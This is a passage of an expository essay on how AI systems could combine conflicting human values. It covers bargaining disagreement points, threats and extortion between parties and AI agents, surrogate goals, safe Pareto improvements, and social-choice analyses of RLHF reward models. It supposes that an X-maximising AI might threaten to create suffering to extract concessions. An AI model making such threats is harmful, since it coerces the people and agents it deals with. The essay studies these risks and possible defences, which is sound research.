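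This is reassuring only because Joe's side has already lost. In a society that slaveholders controlled, the same rule would give them nearly everything and offer the abolitionists the shirts. The enslaved would have hardly any power, so their wishes would count for little. Under equal weights, their wishes would at least count, although they could still be a minority.

Even a tiny group with cruel values can do very well if the designers choose the wrong disagreement point. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting this in the parliamentary model, where each delegate would have a chance of becoming dictator without a deal. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and the others think hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. Without a deal, an ordinary person can expect at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which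 is slightly worse than getting nothing. Ordinary people would therefore give the 1% all the resources in exchange for a promise to do no harm. Yudkowsky agrees that this is enough reason to reject that disagreement point.

### Setting limits before the bargaining

Designers could exclude some preferences, such as any desire for others to suffer. This would exclude the wishes of people who want to create hell, but it would not help most farm animals, because the people who harm them want cheap food and don't particularly want them to suffer. The designers would also have to decide which preferences are cruel. Animal welfarists might want to exclude deep ecologists' approval of predation, while nearly everyone else might want to exclude the wish to painlessly end all life to prevent suffering. A group that expected its preferences to be excluded would have a reason to build its own AI.

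The designers could instead set a minimum standard of treatment that no bargain may violate. Like an absolute constraint, it would remove options before the parties choose among them. If the farming town ruled out the cruel method, the machine would use the kind one whatever weights people had. A low minimum might win wide support. Moret quotes Sotala and Gloor's claim that nearly all plausible value systems would want to avoid astronomical suffering. But a standard that prevented only suffering on that scale would do nothing for 900 animals in one town. A stricter standard would require larger sacrifices from people who don't share the concern behind it. The designers would also have to decide whether it protects ants and whether it covers suffering that the machine allows but doesn't cause.

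A third possibility is to appoint delegates for those who can't speak for themselves. In the farming town, five delegates with the same weight as people would be enough to switch the machine to the kind method, because together with the five residents who object to suffering they would make up 10 of 105 votes, or 9.5%. With four delegates, the share would be 8.7% and the cruel method would win, so whoever decided the number of delegates would in effect choose the method.

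The designers would also have to tell the delegates what to argue for. Farm animals are a fairly easy case, because a delegate can oppose the cruel method. Wild animals are harder, because an animal welfarist speaking for the deer in a nearby forest might ask the machine to keep wolves away, while a deep ecologist speaking for the same deer might ask it to bring the wolves back.

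## Threats and failed agreements

The 1% in Yudkowsky's example actually want to create hell. A party with no interest in hell can gain much the same advantage by making a threat, a commitment to make things worse for another party unless that party gives in. Bargaining rules are open to threats because their outcomes depend on what would happen without a deal, which a party can sometimes change.

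Suppose two parties have 100 points to divide and get nothing if they disagree. Nash's rule gives them 50 each. Now suppose the first party can commit to responding to failed talks with an action worth −10 to itself and −40 to the second party. If the first party's share is u, the rule maximises the product of gains, (u + 10)(140 − u), which is highest at u = 65. The first party now gets 65 and the second gets 35, so the first party gains 15 points from a threat it never carries out.

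In this example, the first party's share is 50 plus half the difference between the two disagreement scores. A threat therefore increases the share of the party making it whenever it would hurt the target more than that party, and the increase grows with the harm to the target. If the threatened outcome were worth −110 to the second party, the first would get all 100 points. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is harder to exploit, but the original threat would still move its division from 50–50 to 56–44.

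The second party could make a matching threat. If both parties would carry out their threats after a breakdown, each would end up at −50 instead of zero, and Nash's rule would again give an equal split. Neither party would have gained anything, but a breakdown would now be much worse for both.

The first party has to commit to its threat in advance because once the talks have failed, carrying it out would only lose the party another 10 points. People often can't make such commitments believable. If superintelligence made contracts impossible to break, as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect, it might also make threats impossible to withdraw.

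### Which moral views lose most

A threat works best when it targets what the victim most wants to avoid, which for downside-focused people is suffering. In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

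If Bob refuses and Alice carries out the threat, the result could be worse than suffering that arises as a by-product. A system that runs the painful algorithm causes suffering only where that increases its output, while someone making a threat has a reason to look for the method that causes the most suffering for the resources used.

Suppose 99% of a future's resources support good lives and 1% go to carrying out threats. Someone who gives the good and bad units equal weight would score this future at 98 out of a possible 100. Someone who thinks the bad units matter a hundred times as much would score it at −1, worse than an empty universe. People who weigh happiness and suffering equally could reach a similar conclusion if extreme misery took far fewer resources to produce than extreme happiness.

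Moorhouse and MacAskill ask on which moral views we could still expect a "mostly-great future", one that achieves most of the value it could have had, if a small but meaningful share of resources went to carrying out threats. Their answer depends partly on whether a view is bounded above, meaning that it limits how good a future can be. It also depends on whether the view combines goods and bads into one total or keeps separate totals. With a single total, extra goods can make up for some bads, but with separate totals, the goods may reach their limit while the bads keep growing.

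| Limit on how good a future can be | Goods and bads | Do bads weigh heavily? | Mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Combined | No | Likely |
| Yes | Combined | Yes | Unlikely |
| Yes | Separate | Either | Unlikely |
| No | Either | No | Uncertain |
| No | Either | Yes | Unlikely |

On views that total goods and bads separately, the future could well have zero or negative value. If the limit on bads is at least as large as the limit on goods, society will probably reach both, and the net value will be at most zero. If bads have no limit, or a far larger one, they will probably outweigh the goods.

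Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if society could prevent threats, trade could lead to a mostly-great future on every view except those that are linear in resources, which gain little from trading with each other. They conclude that preventing threats is worth a lot of effort.

These are judgements about broad types of view. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't estimate how many threats people or AI systems would carry out, and they acknowledge that they haven't studied the subject closely. Little has been published about it, partly because researchers worry that spreading the ideas could make threats more common. Extortion could also do damage even if nobody carries out a threat. If people with good values are less willing to threaten others, they could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing.

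### Whether a maximiser is safer

A paperclip maximiser gives suffering no weight, so nobody can extract anything from it by threatening to torture people. If its designers add a cooperation term to its objective for the sake of people who prioritise reducing suffering, the maximiser loses points when suffering occurs, and an adversary can extract concessions by threatening to cause it. The more value systems a design responds to, the more kinds of harm an adversary can threaten.

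A paperclip maximiser without cooperation terms is still vulnerable to threats. Somebody could threaten to melt its paperclips, for example. It would give in if it expected to lose fewer paperclips by complying than by refusing, counting any losses from further threats that complying might encourage.

An agent that ignores a threat minds the threatened harm but refuses to give in, whereas an agent can't be threatened at all if nobody can do anything it would mind. Designers could make a system immune to threats of suffering by making it indifferent to suffering, but it would then also be willing to run the painful algorithm. An adversary could still threaten the system's downside-focused designers directly, because they would still care about suffering.

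A maximiser without cooperation terms might also make threats itself. If threatening to create suffering would get it more X, nothing in its objective counts against making the threat. In a world with several powerful systems, such a maximiser could be a greater danger to downside-focused people than a system that others could exploit.

If a machine maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights, its owners gain nothing from threatening each other, because its choices don't depend on the disagreement point (what each owner would get if they failed to agree). But the owners could have used threats when they negotiated the weights, and outsiders could still threaten to harm anything the machine values.

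### Different ideas of a fair split

Parties can also fail to agree even when nobody makes a threat and everybody wants to cooperate. Suppose two people each have to choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and neither enjoys going alone. If they both choose Bach, the first gets a payoff of 4 and the second gets 1. If they both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0.

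Bach gives the higher total, while Stravinsky gives a more equal split. Under Nash's rule, they would toss a coin, which gives the first person 3 on average and the second 1.5. Each answer rests on a reasonable principle, but if the first person goes to Bach to maximise the total and the second goes to Stravinsky for equality, they both get nothing.

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call this "normative disagreement" and test whether it causes learning agents to fail to cooperate. They used two games that each had one obvious way to cooperate and two in which the players could disagree about what was fair. The first two were a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which a red player and a blue player collect red and blue coins on a grid. Each player gets 1 point for taking any coin but loses 2 when the other player takes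 a coin of the first player's colour, so both do best overall by taking only coins of their own colour.

The two harder games were a repeated version of the concert problem and a new coin game. The coin game has a "cooperation coin", which the players can collect only by moving onto it together, and a "disagreement coin", which only the player of the matching colour can collect. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest total reward but benefits one player more. A fairer arrangement sometimes lets the other player take a disagreement coin.

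The experiments used two kinds of learning agent. LOLA adjusts its behaviour based partly on how the change will affect what the other agent learns. amTFT, a version of tit-for-tat, learns one policy that maximises a chosen measure of the players' joint welfare and another that punishes the opponent. It cooperates until it detects a defection, then punishes. For some amTFT agents the welfare measure was total reward, and for others it was total reward minus a penalty for inequality.

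Agents that had trained separately usually cooperated in the two easier games. In the harder ones, they did slightly worse than agents that had trained together if both partners followed the same idea of welfare, and much worse if they followed different ones. LOLA agents aren't given any idea of welfare, but in the concert game, separate training runs settled on different concerts. An agent that did well with its training partner could therefore fail with an agent from another run.

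The table gives scores for amTFT agents in the new coin game. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 means the result was the best possible by at least one of the two welfare measures. The rows show what one player maximises, and the columns show what the other maximises.

| | Total reward | Total with inequality penalty | Willing to use either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
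| Total with inequality penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Willing to use either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the agents disagreed about fairness, the score was 0.12 with the measures assigned one way and 0.92 with them swapped. The swap probably raised the score because each agent then followed the principle that favoured the other, so neither had much to punish. Disagreement about fairness seems to do the most damage when each party holds the view that benefits it.

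Stastny and colleagues found that amTFT agents sometimes mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it. To prevent this, they gave an agent a set of acceptable welfare measures. If its opponent appears to follow another measure in the set, the agent picks again from the set at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the measures. Using this method for one agent raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent used it. In the concert game, the agents failed to coordinate only when their sets shared no measure.

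However, a stubborn opponent can exploit a flexible agent. If the first concert-goer will accept either principle and the second insists on equality, they will always go to Stravinsky, and the first will get 2 instead of 4. Each party therefore has a reason to be stubborn if it expects the other to be flexible, but if both are stubborn, they get nothing. Stastny and colleagues prove that, in games of this kind, a policy that cooperates well enough with people who follow different principles can be exploited.

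The experiments used small networks and simple games, and the amTFT agents knew each other's rewards. Real parties may hide what they want, which would make it harder to tell a sincere view about fairness from a convenient one.

### Why capable systems might still fight

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even highly intelligent systems might fail to avoid a conflict that is bad for all of them. It uses the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example. The American and Soviet governments came close to nuclear war even though both would have considered it a catastrophe, and a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev might not have been certain to avoid it.

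Intelligent systems may fail to reach an agreement partly because several deals may be better for everyone than fighting, and intelligence alone doesn't determine which to choose. Suppose one system offers another a share of some territory, and a rejected offer leads to war. The second system may have committed itself to rejecting unfair offers so that others can't exploit it. It could have acquired this commitment in training, by imitating people, or because its developers wanted it to commit before its rivals did. If the two systems have different ideas of what is fair, the second may reject the first's offer, leading to a war that neither wants.

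The systems could also begin with different beliefs about each other. One might think its threat is credible while the other thinks it is a bluff. In a machine-learning system, these beliefs could depend on the opponents it trained against or on the random numbers used to initialise it. They might persist because evidence about how another agent would behave in a crisis often fits more than one explanation.

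Human behaviour offers some support for this. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. In research cited by the article, average offers usually ranged from 42% to 48% among Western university students and from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. Some studies also find that people cooperate less with people from other cultures than with people from their own, although distrust of strangers could explain this equally well.

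Systems that disagree about a fair division could try to agree on a rule for settling the disagreement. But each possible rule would favour one of them, so they would have to bargain over the rule, and then over how to choose the rule. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes this as "incompatibility problems all the way down". It grants that reasonable systems might escape the regress by looking together for principles they can both accept, but sees no guarantee that training will produce such systems.

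It suggests that developers are better placed to solve the problem before they build the systems. At that stage they know less about which arrangement would favour them, so they have less to argue over, and they can see clearly that a war would be terrible. They could train their systems to be compatible or build one system together. Either would require a deal about whose interests the arrangement favours, and that deal could also fail, especially if the developers are racing and each has to decide before seeing what the other has done.

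### Refusing threats and ignoring them in the rule

The most direct defence against a threat is never to give in. If the second party in the opening example could convince the first that it would always refuse less than 50, the threat would be pointless, because the first party would lose 10 points by carrying it out and gain nothing.

The first party may not believe this, or may have already committed itself. Suppose it carries out the threat with probability q and otherwise accepts an equal split. The second party can then expect 50 − 90q by refusing and 35 by giving in, so refusing is better only if q is below one in six. A reputation for refusing might deter later threats and so justify a greater risk. But if a downside-focused party refuses and the threat is carried out, the result is the suffering it most wanted to prevent.

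A system that refuses threats also has to recognise them. The suffering reducers, for example, might tell the X maximiser that they would leave the computers off if they won. This is a threat if they say it only to get a better deal, but not if they plan to do it anyway, and the words are the same in both cases. A rule to reject anything that looks unfair could also cause conflict between honest parties who disagree about what is fair.

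The designers of a shared machine could instead choose a disagreement point that doesn't depend on threats. They might set it at what each party would get if everyone pursued their own aims and nobody tried to influence the bargain. In the opening example, that point would be 0 for each party, and the machine would divide the 100 points equally whatever the first party threatened to do.

This rule removes the reward for making threats within the bargain, but the designers have to estimate how the parties would have behaved without a bargain. The parties may disagree about that estimate, particularly if they have been threatening each other for years. A party that could get more through threats may also refuse to join. The rule has no effect on outsiders, who can still threaten the machine after its owners have agreed.

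### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is meant to make a threat harmless if someone carries it out. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning the $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. She has the same chance of getting her way, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

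In the opening example, the second party's agent could treat a harmless act as worth −40, provided the act would also lower the first party's score by 10. The rule would still divide the points 65–35, so a surrogate goal doesn't prevent extortion. It protects the second party if the talks fail, because its real score would then be 0 instead of −40. This could be especially valuable to downside-focused people, whose main concern is the harm from executed threats.

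Alice loses nothing from this arrangement, whereas a commitment never to give in would take away her bargaining power. Bob also doesn't need to work out how strong her position is. But Alice must believe that the agent cares about the burned money as much as it would about the advertisements. If it cares about both equally, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. To give her one, Bob could make the agent slightly less likely to give in to threats involving the advertisements, though this could backfire if Alice didn't know about the surrogate goal.

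Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt the goal of preventing money from being burned. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. They wanted a model to give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

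The researchers compared a simple prompt, fine-tuning (further training on examples), and two versions of a three-step method. The model first decides whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrites the threat as an ordinary one, then responds to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation, because a model that had seen the original, harmless threat might be less inclined to give in. In the second version, the researchers also fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

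Fine-tuning matched the original responses most closely, the three-step method was almost as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers also tested the models on 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, to check that the models didn't start protecting money for its own sake. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour by at most about 1% to 5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The researchers judged the three-step method best overall.

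These results show that a model can imitate the right pattern of responses, but not that a surrogate goal would work against a real opponent. The experiments used older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the models could only give in or refuse. No opponent had to decide whether to believe the agent or which threat to make. The researchers also had to adjust the prompts because some models seemed inclined never to give in, while others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. A suitable surrogate may be hard to find in more complicated cases, such as when a threat against one party would also harm a third.

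### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of what Oesterheld and Conitzer call safe Pareto improvements. Two parties who delegate a negotiation to AI agents may be unable to predict the outcome. A safe Pareto improvement changes the agents' instructions so that every party does at least as well as it would have under the original ones, whatever that outcome would have been. The parties can therefore accept the change without agreeing on who would have won.

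Suppose the new instructions in the opening example leave every successful deal unchanged but replace the executed threat, worth −10 to the first party and −40 to the second, with the harmless act, worth −10 and 0. The first party does equally well in every case, and the second does better in the case where the threat would have been carried out.

Oesterheld and Conitzer concentrate on changing the payoffs the agents pursue. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, allow other changes, including what they call "renegotiation". Each party submits a program to act for it. If the original instructions would lead to a wasteful outcome, and both programs allow renegotiation, they switch to an outcome that is at least as good for both parties. In the concert problem, two programs about to choose different concerts could toss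 a coin to choose one for both. Each party would then get something instead of nothing, without having to give up its view of fairness before the negotiation.

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) concerns how to identify safe improvements without first predicting which outcome the players would reach. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) covers how widely such improvements can be used.

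The parties still have to agree on which improvement to use. When the concert programs are about to fail, the coin toss, Bach and Stravinsky are all better for both parties than going alone, but the first person prefers Bach and the second prefers Stravinsky, so they could disagree about the renegotiation for the same reason they disagreed about the concert. The guarantee also assumes that the new instructions don't otherwise change how the parties bargain. But a party that knows a breakdown will no longer do much harm may demand more and let the talks fail more often.

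## How AI systems trained today combine conflicting values

The dominant method for teaching a language model what people want is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two answers to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a single score. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

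The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A scores d points more than answer B, the formula predicts that a rater will pick A with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−d</sup>). Equal scores give A an even chance, and a one-point lead gives it a 73% chance. Developers train the reward model to produce the scores that best predict the raters' choices.

The reward model has to give each answer one score even when raters disagree. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method treats conflicting choices as noisy readings of a view that everyone shares. When people actually want different things, fitting the scores amounts to holding a vote, though the developers may never have chosen a voting rule.

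### Two groups of raters

Suppose a farmer asks a language model how to house hens. It can recommend a cruel method or a kind one that costs slightly more. Of 100 raters, 90 care mostly about cost and value the cruel answer at 1 and the kind answer at 0.9. The other ten care about the hens and value the cruel answer at 0 and the kind one at 1. The values sum to 90 for the cruel answer and 91 for the kind one.

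The developers see only which answer each rater picks, not these values. Suppose each rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with d equal to five times the difference between that rater's two values. A rater from the majority then picks the cruel answer 62% of the time, and a rater from the minority picks the kind answer 99% of the time. The cruel answer wins 56% of all comparisons, so the reward model scores it about 0.24 points higher.

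The minority's strong concern has little effect because nobody can pick an answer more than 100% of the time. If the ten raters minded the cruelty twice as much, the cruel answer's share of wins would fall only from 56.1% to 56.0%. The minority would have to make up about 20% of the raters for the kind answer to win. If the developers could add up the raters' actual values, about 9% would be enough.

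The last stage of training can turn this small lead into a large one. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of an answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If the model originally gave each answer half the time, it would recommend the cruel method 56% of the time after weak training, and 92% of the time if the training pressure were ten times as strong.

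Like the animals in the farming town, the hens count only through the people who speak for them.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

With unlimited data and a reward model that can score each answer independently, RLHF ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a rater prefers the answer to another one drawn at random. Halpern and colleagues note that this rule favours widely acceptable answers over those that a narrow majority likes best.

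Rewarding answers by the share of comparisons they win can help a minority. Suppose 60 raters rank the cruel answer first, the moderate one second and the kind one last, while 40 rank the moderate answer first, the kind one second and the cruel one last. The cruel answer wins 60% of its comparisons. The moderate answer wins 70%, because everyone prefers it to the kind one, so it gets the highest reward even though most raters prefer the cruel answer.

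But the result depends on which answers the raters compare. If the set also contained three rewordings of the cruel answer, each version of the cruel answer would win 54% of its comparisons and the moderate answer only 52%. This problem is realistic because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to an answer when many others are close to it, though somebody has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

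A real reward model can also break the Pareto condition that Harsanyi's theorem and Nash's rule both include. It scores all answers with the same set of parameters, so adjusting the score of one answer changes the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, for a simple class of reward models, the best fit to the data can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. Later work extended the result to richer classes of models.

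Some developers record only the majority's choice for each pair, which discards disagreement before they fit the scores. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared five ways of handling disagreement among people who rated answers. Keeping every rating reduced the trained model's toxicity score by 0.242, and averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229. Majority voting and keeping only unanimous ratings did worse.

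### How far training can miss what people want

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much a training method can lose by learning only from comparisons. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the trained model delivers. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the average utility they could have had.

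They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with differences in utility multiplied by a number β. (In the example with the hens, β was 5.) If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>)/(1 − e<sup>−β</sup>)

however many people take part. When β is 5, this is about 2.5.

The proof uses a small minority with a strong preference. Suppose 1% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at about 0.004. With these values, every answer wins half its comparisons against every other. The special answer is worth about 2.5 times as much as any other on average, but this can't be detected from the data, so any method can only guess which answer is special.

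RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Without the penalty for drifting from the original model, RLHF's distortion grows at least in proportion to β for large β, but can't exceed the square of the expression above. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

A reward model may be accurate about common answers and wrong about the ones the language model can actually give. Suppose 97% of people value answer C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while 3% value B at 1 and the others at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, and β is 5. A beats C about 3.2% of the time and B beats C about 3.6% of the time, so B gets a higher reward than A. If the original model almost never wrote C, the penalty for departing from that model keeps it from learning to, and training pushes it towards B. People value B at 0.03 on average and A at 0.19. The error here favours the minority, and the other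 97% get an answer they value at 0 instead of one they value at 0.2.

These are worst cases, and the exponential result holds only when the answers raters compare differ greatly from those the original model tends to write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two sets of answers match.

They also show that an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), always achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. Like Ecoffet and Lehman's Nash voting, it doesn't use Nash's bargaining rule, despite its name. It drops the reward model and looks for a policy, π, that does as well as possible against its toughest rival, π′:

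max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>π′</sub> P(π beats π′)

where P is the probability that a random person prefers π's answer. If one answer beats every other, NLHF always gives that answer. If majority preferences are circular, as they can be in a moral parliament, it mixes the answers in the circle.

NLHF would recommend the cruel method every time, because that answer wins 56% of comparisons. By Gölz and colleagues' measure this is nearly harmless, since the average utility is 0.90 when it could have been 0.91. But the people who care about hens get 0 when they could have had 1, so a guarantee about the average can hold even when a minority fares badly.

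*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds a related gap between RLHF and the aim of maximising total welfare. Slightly increasing the weight of one source of training data may raise welfare, while doing the same for another may lower it. RLHF ensures only that these effects average to zero. Maximising welfare would require each effect to be zero, so developers could still raise welfare by changing the weights.

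### Giving different people different answers

An AI system can protect a minority by giving different users different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes a method for systems that have some information about their users, such as their settings or earlier conversations. The developers list groups in advance, which may overlap. The method trains one model so that the members of each group would not, on average, much prefer any fixed mix of answers to the ones they get.

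The researchers tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison from each person. They measured distortion, or how far each group fell short of the best fixed mix for that group. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under NLHF.

This works for coffee because one person's cup makes no difference to anyone else's, but it can't settle how to treat the hens. A model that recommended the cruel method to people who want cheap eggs and the kind method to people who love animals would please both groups of users, but the second group cares about all the hens, including those on other people's farms.

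### Replacing the average

When everyone has to live with the same policy, developers can change the rule that combines the groups' rewards. *Projection Optimization* (2025) uses a formula that covers the main options. If r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>m</sub> are the rewards and α<sub>1</sub> to α<sub>m</sub> are weights that add up to 1, the combined reward is

(α<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + α<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub><sup>p</sup>)<sup>1/p</sup>

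where p is at most 1. At p = 1 this is a weighted average. As p approaches 0 it becomes a product, with the weights as exponents, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest reward of all.

The choice greatly affects the hens. Suppose the model can mix its answers and recommends the kind method a fraction x of the time. A rater from the majority gets 1 − 0.1x, and one from the minority gets x. The table shows how often the model would recommend the kind method under each rule if 10% or 5% of raters care about the hens.

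| Rule | 10% care | 5% care |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF without the penalty, or NLHF | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the raters' actual utilities | 100% | 0% |
| Product of all the raters' utilities | 100% | 50% |
| Product of the two groups' utilities | 100% | 100% |
| Utility of the worse-off group | 91% | 91% |

The last two rules ignore group size, so a single rater who formed their own group could determine the outcome. That rater could be an animal welfarist, which would be good for hens, or someone who wanted the hens to suffer.

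The best-known method of this kind is *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), which fits a separate reward model for each group and trains the language model to maximise

min<sub>u</sub> F<sub>u</sub>(π) − β × (distance from the original model)

where F<sub>u</sub>(π) is the average reward that group u gets from policy π, and β here sets the size of the penalty. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that this does poorly when the worst-off group is also a small minority, which is the case where protection matters most. Their own method learns traits that the groups have in common, so that data from large groups help it to understand small ones. Its win rate was up to 20% better than that of MaxMin-RLHF in tests on several language tasks.

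In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) also separate the groups' preferences when learning rewards. In a controlled test, this raised overall accuracy at matching people's preferences from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The test contained no noise, so the original failure came from averaging rather than careless raters.

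*APPA* (2026) changes the rule during training. While the groups' rewards are unequal, it gives extra weight to groups that are doing badly, and once they are nearly equal it goes back to a plain average. On one set of questions, its fairness index ended at 0.999 or higher, where 1 means that all groups get the same reward. But the index measures only equality, so it would also be 1 if every group were served equally badly.

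### Products of rewards

The product rule resembles Nash's bargaining rule. Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026), in *Multi-User Dueling Bandits*, study it in a simple setting where a system repeatedly offers two options and sees which one each user prefers. A user's score for an option is twice the probability that they would choose it over their favourite, so the favourite scores 1 and an option they would never choose over it scores 0. The system tries to maximise the product of the users' average scores:

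s̄<sub>1</sub> × s̄<sub>2</sub> × … × s̄<sub>D</sub>

Learning to be fair in this sense is provably slow. To discover how much a user dislikes an option, the system has to compare it with that user's favourite, which everybody else may hate. The total shortfall after T rounds can grow in proportion to T<sup>2/3</sup>, while a system that learns one set of preferences can keep it proportional to the logarithm of T. Going from a thousand rounds to a million multiplies the first shortfall by 100 but only doubles the second.

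Ordinary training data may not contain enough information to apply a product rule. Suppose one answer gives everybody a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the product is higher for the first answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart. The time people take to choose can also indicate how much they care.

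Once developers have estimated each party's rewards, they can switch comparatively easily between rules for combining them. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses the product as its main rule and shows that its theoretical guarantees improve with more data at the same rate if the average or the minimum replaces it. The choice between these rules is therefore mostly ethical.

An early experiment, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), compared three rules for choosing a statement for a group. The system wrote candidate statements, predicted how each participant would score them, and picked one by the mean, minimum or product of those predictions. Training significantly raised the agreement of the least satisfied participant even when the system used the mean. The choice of rule may therefore matter less when a good compromise exists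 and the model can write it.

*GTAlign* (2025) multiplies the user's welfare by the model's, instead of multiplying the rewards of different groups. This design produced the highest combined welfare of the four reward designs compared in the paper, with an average improvement of 7.2% across tasks.

Training can maximise a Nash product even when nobody has chosen that objective. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) considers a model that developers repeatedly retrain on its own outputs, after people with different preferences have selected the ones they like. If one preference guides a share q of the selections and a very different one guides the rest, the model ends up serving the first preference a share q of the time. This mixture maximises a Nash product with weights q and 1 − q. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) makes this kind of proportional representation an explicit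 aim.

The product rules in the table measure utility from a fixed zero, whereas a full bargain would measure it from what each group could expect without a deal. If the farmer would use the cruel method anyway, any move towards the kind one makes the 90 raters worse off, so they would refuse it. Under Nash's rule, the farmer would then keep using the cruel method. The product rules protect the hens only because they don't require the majority's consent.

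### Training models to negotiate

*Learning to Negotiate* has copies of a language model argue for conflicting instructions and trains them on the result. This is closer to bargaining because the outcome depends on what the copies say to each other, and they may fail to agree.

In the hardest pair of instructions, one called for a perfectly orderly plan and the other for a plan with randomness and chaos. The copies reached agreement in 82.5% of cases, after 3.19 rounds on average. Scores for alignment with collective values varied little between pairs, from 4.36 to 4.88, which suggests the invented personas were not very hard to reconcile. Real animal welfarists and farmers might be harder to reconcile. The copies also have no stake of their own in the outcome, and a party that did might make threats or walk away.

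### Approximating what people would agree to

An AI system would take far too long if it properly worked out what everyone affected by each decision would agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* therefore proposes that the system approximate the agreement, and put in more effort when the case is unusual and the stakes are high.

Approximations of bargaining range from assembling the people concerned, to simulating their negotiation, to following a rule that past negotiations might have produced. For example, a rule that bans noise after 10 p.m. saves neighbours from negotiating over every party. If all the neighbours have agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, applying the rule would defeat its purpose.

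In the formal version, each method m leads to some arrangement x<sub>m</sub>, and the system picks the method that maximises the expected value of

Δu<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>m</sub>) × Δu<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>m</sub>) × … × Δu<sub>N</sub>(x<sub>m</sub>) − C(m, x<sub>m</sub>)

where Δu<sub>i</sub> is person i's gain over the disagreement point, and C is what the method costs in computation and other effort. The first part is Nash's product.

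The researchers tested the idea by prompting four models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini), without training them. One prompt asked for a yes or no with no further guidance. Another told the model to find the most obvious rules and apply them. A third told it to list the people involved and the possible actions, then simulate a negotiation. The last told it to choose between rules and negotiation, and to negotiate only if the situation was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate.

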